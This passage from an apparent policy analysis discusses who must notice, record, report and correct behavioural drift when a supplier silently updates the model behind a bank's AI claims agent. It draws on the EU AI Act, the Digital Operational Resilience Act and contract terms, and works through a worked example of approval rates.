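A company's agent can start dealing with agents outside the company's control without the company noticing. This happens to a bank, for example, when a customer starts using an AI agent to file claims. Reid and colleagues also argue that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions and guardrails. Where a supplier runs the agent or its model, they treat the supplier and the customer as jointly deploying one agent. This is a sensible way to analyse failures, but it doesn't establish which of the two must report a change or pay for its effects.

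### When an update makes a bank's agent approve more claims

Suppose an agent at a European bank decides claims from customers who say they didn't make a card payment. The supplier moves the agent to a new model without notice, and the approval rate rises from 60% to 70%. At 1,000 claims a day averaging €80 each, the bank pays out an extra €8,000 a day.

Deciding such claims is probably not a high-risk use, so Articles 12, 14, 26 and 72 wouldn't apply even after December 2027. However, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires the bank, among other things, to record, test and approve changes to its computer systems. This is hard to do if the bank doesn't know about a change.

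The bank's legal risk also depends on the direction of the drift. EU payment law generally requires banks to refund payments that customers didn't authorise, so the bank could have been breaking that law if the update had made the agent refuse more valid claims. Extra approvals mostly cost the bank its own money, and some may be for claims that the old model wrongly refused.

If the bank had instead bought an agent to assess loan applications, the AI Act would assign more of the monitoring work once its high-risk rules applied to the agent.

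| Task | Supplier | Bank | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Analyse the agent's performance across its customers | Monitor it under financial governance rules | How large a rise in approvals matters |
| Record | Build in logging | Keep the logs it controls | Whether the bank can see which model made each decision |
| Report | Notify authorities of serious incidents | Tell the supplier, and the authorities if people's safety or rights are at risk | Advance notice of an ordinary update |
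| Correct | Fix or withdraw an agent that no longer complies | Override the agent or stop using it | A return to the old model, and who pays for bad loans |

A rise in loan approvals might not be reportable. If the agent lent slightly too freely to everyone, the bank could lose a lot of money without this counting as a serious incident under the Act. But the bank and the supplier would probably have to report a breach of fundamental rights if the agent relaxed its standards only for men.

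Contracts with suppliers have to cover what the law leaves open. If a bank builds a high-risk agent itself, the AI Act requires a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical help the bank needs, but the parties have to work out the details. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires contracts for important services to include notice of developments that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet agreed service levels. If those levels cover only speed and availability, the supplier may not have to give notice of an update that changes what the agent approves.

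IMDA advises companies to consider contract terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection. To address drift, the bank should add terms that require advance notice of model changes, access to the new model for testing, continued access to the old one, and a record of which version was used for each decision. The bank also needs a term on who bears the losses if the supplier changes the model without notice.

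The bank could detect a rise like this one within a short notice period. It would need about 350 claims with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% approval rate from a 70% one, which is less than a day's work for the agent. Finding out whether the extra approvals are mistakes takes longer, because employees have to investigate the payments, so a month's notice would be more useful than a week's.

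A small bank may be unable to get such terms from a large supplier. When a contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises companies to reconsider whether the deployment is still within their tolerance for risk. The bank could keep the agent but let it approve only claims below €50, and send the rest to employees.
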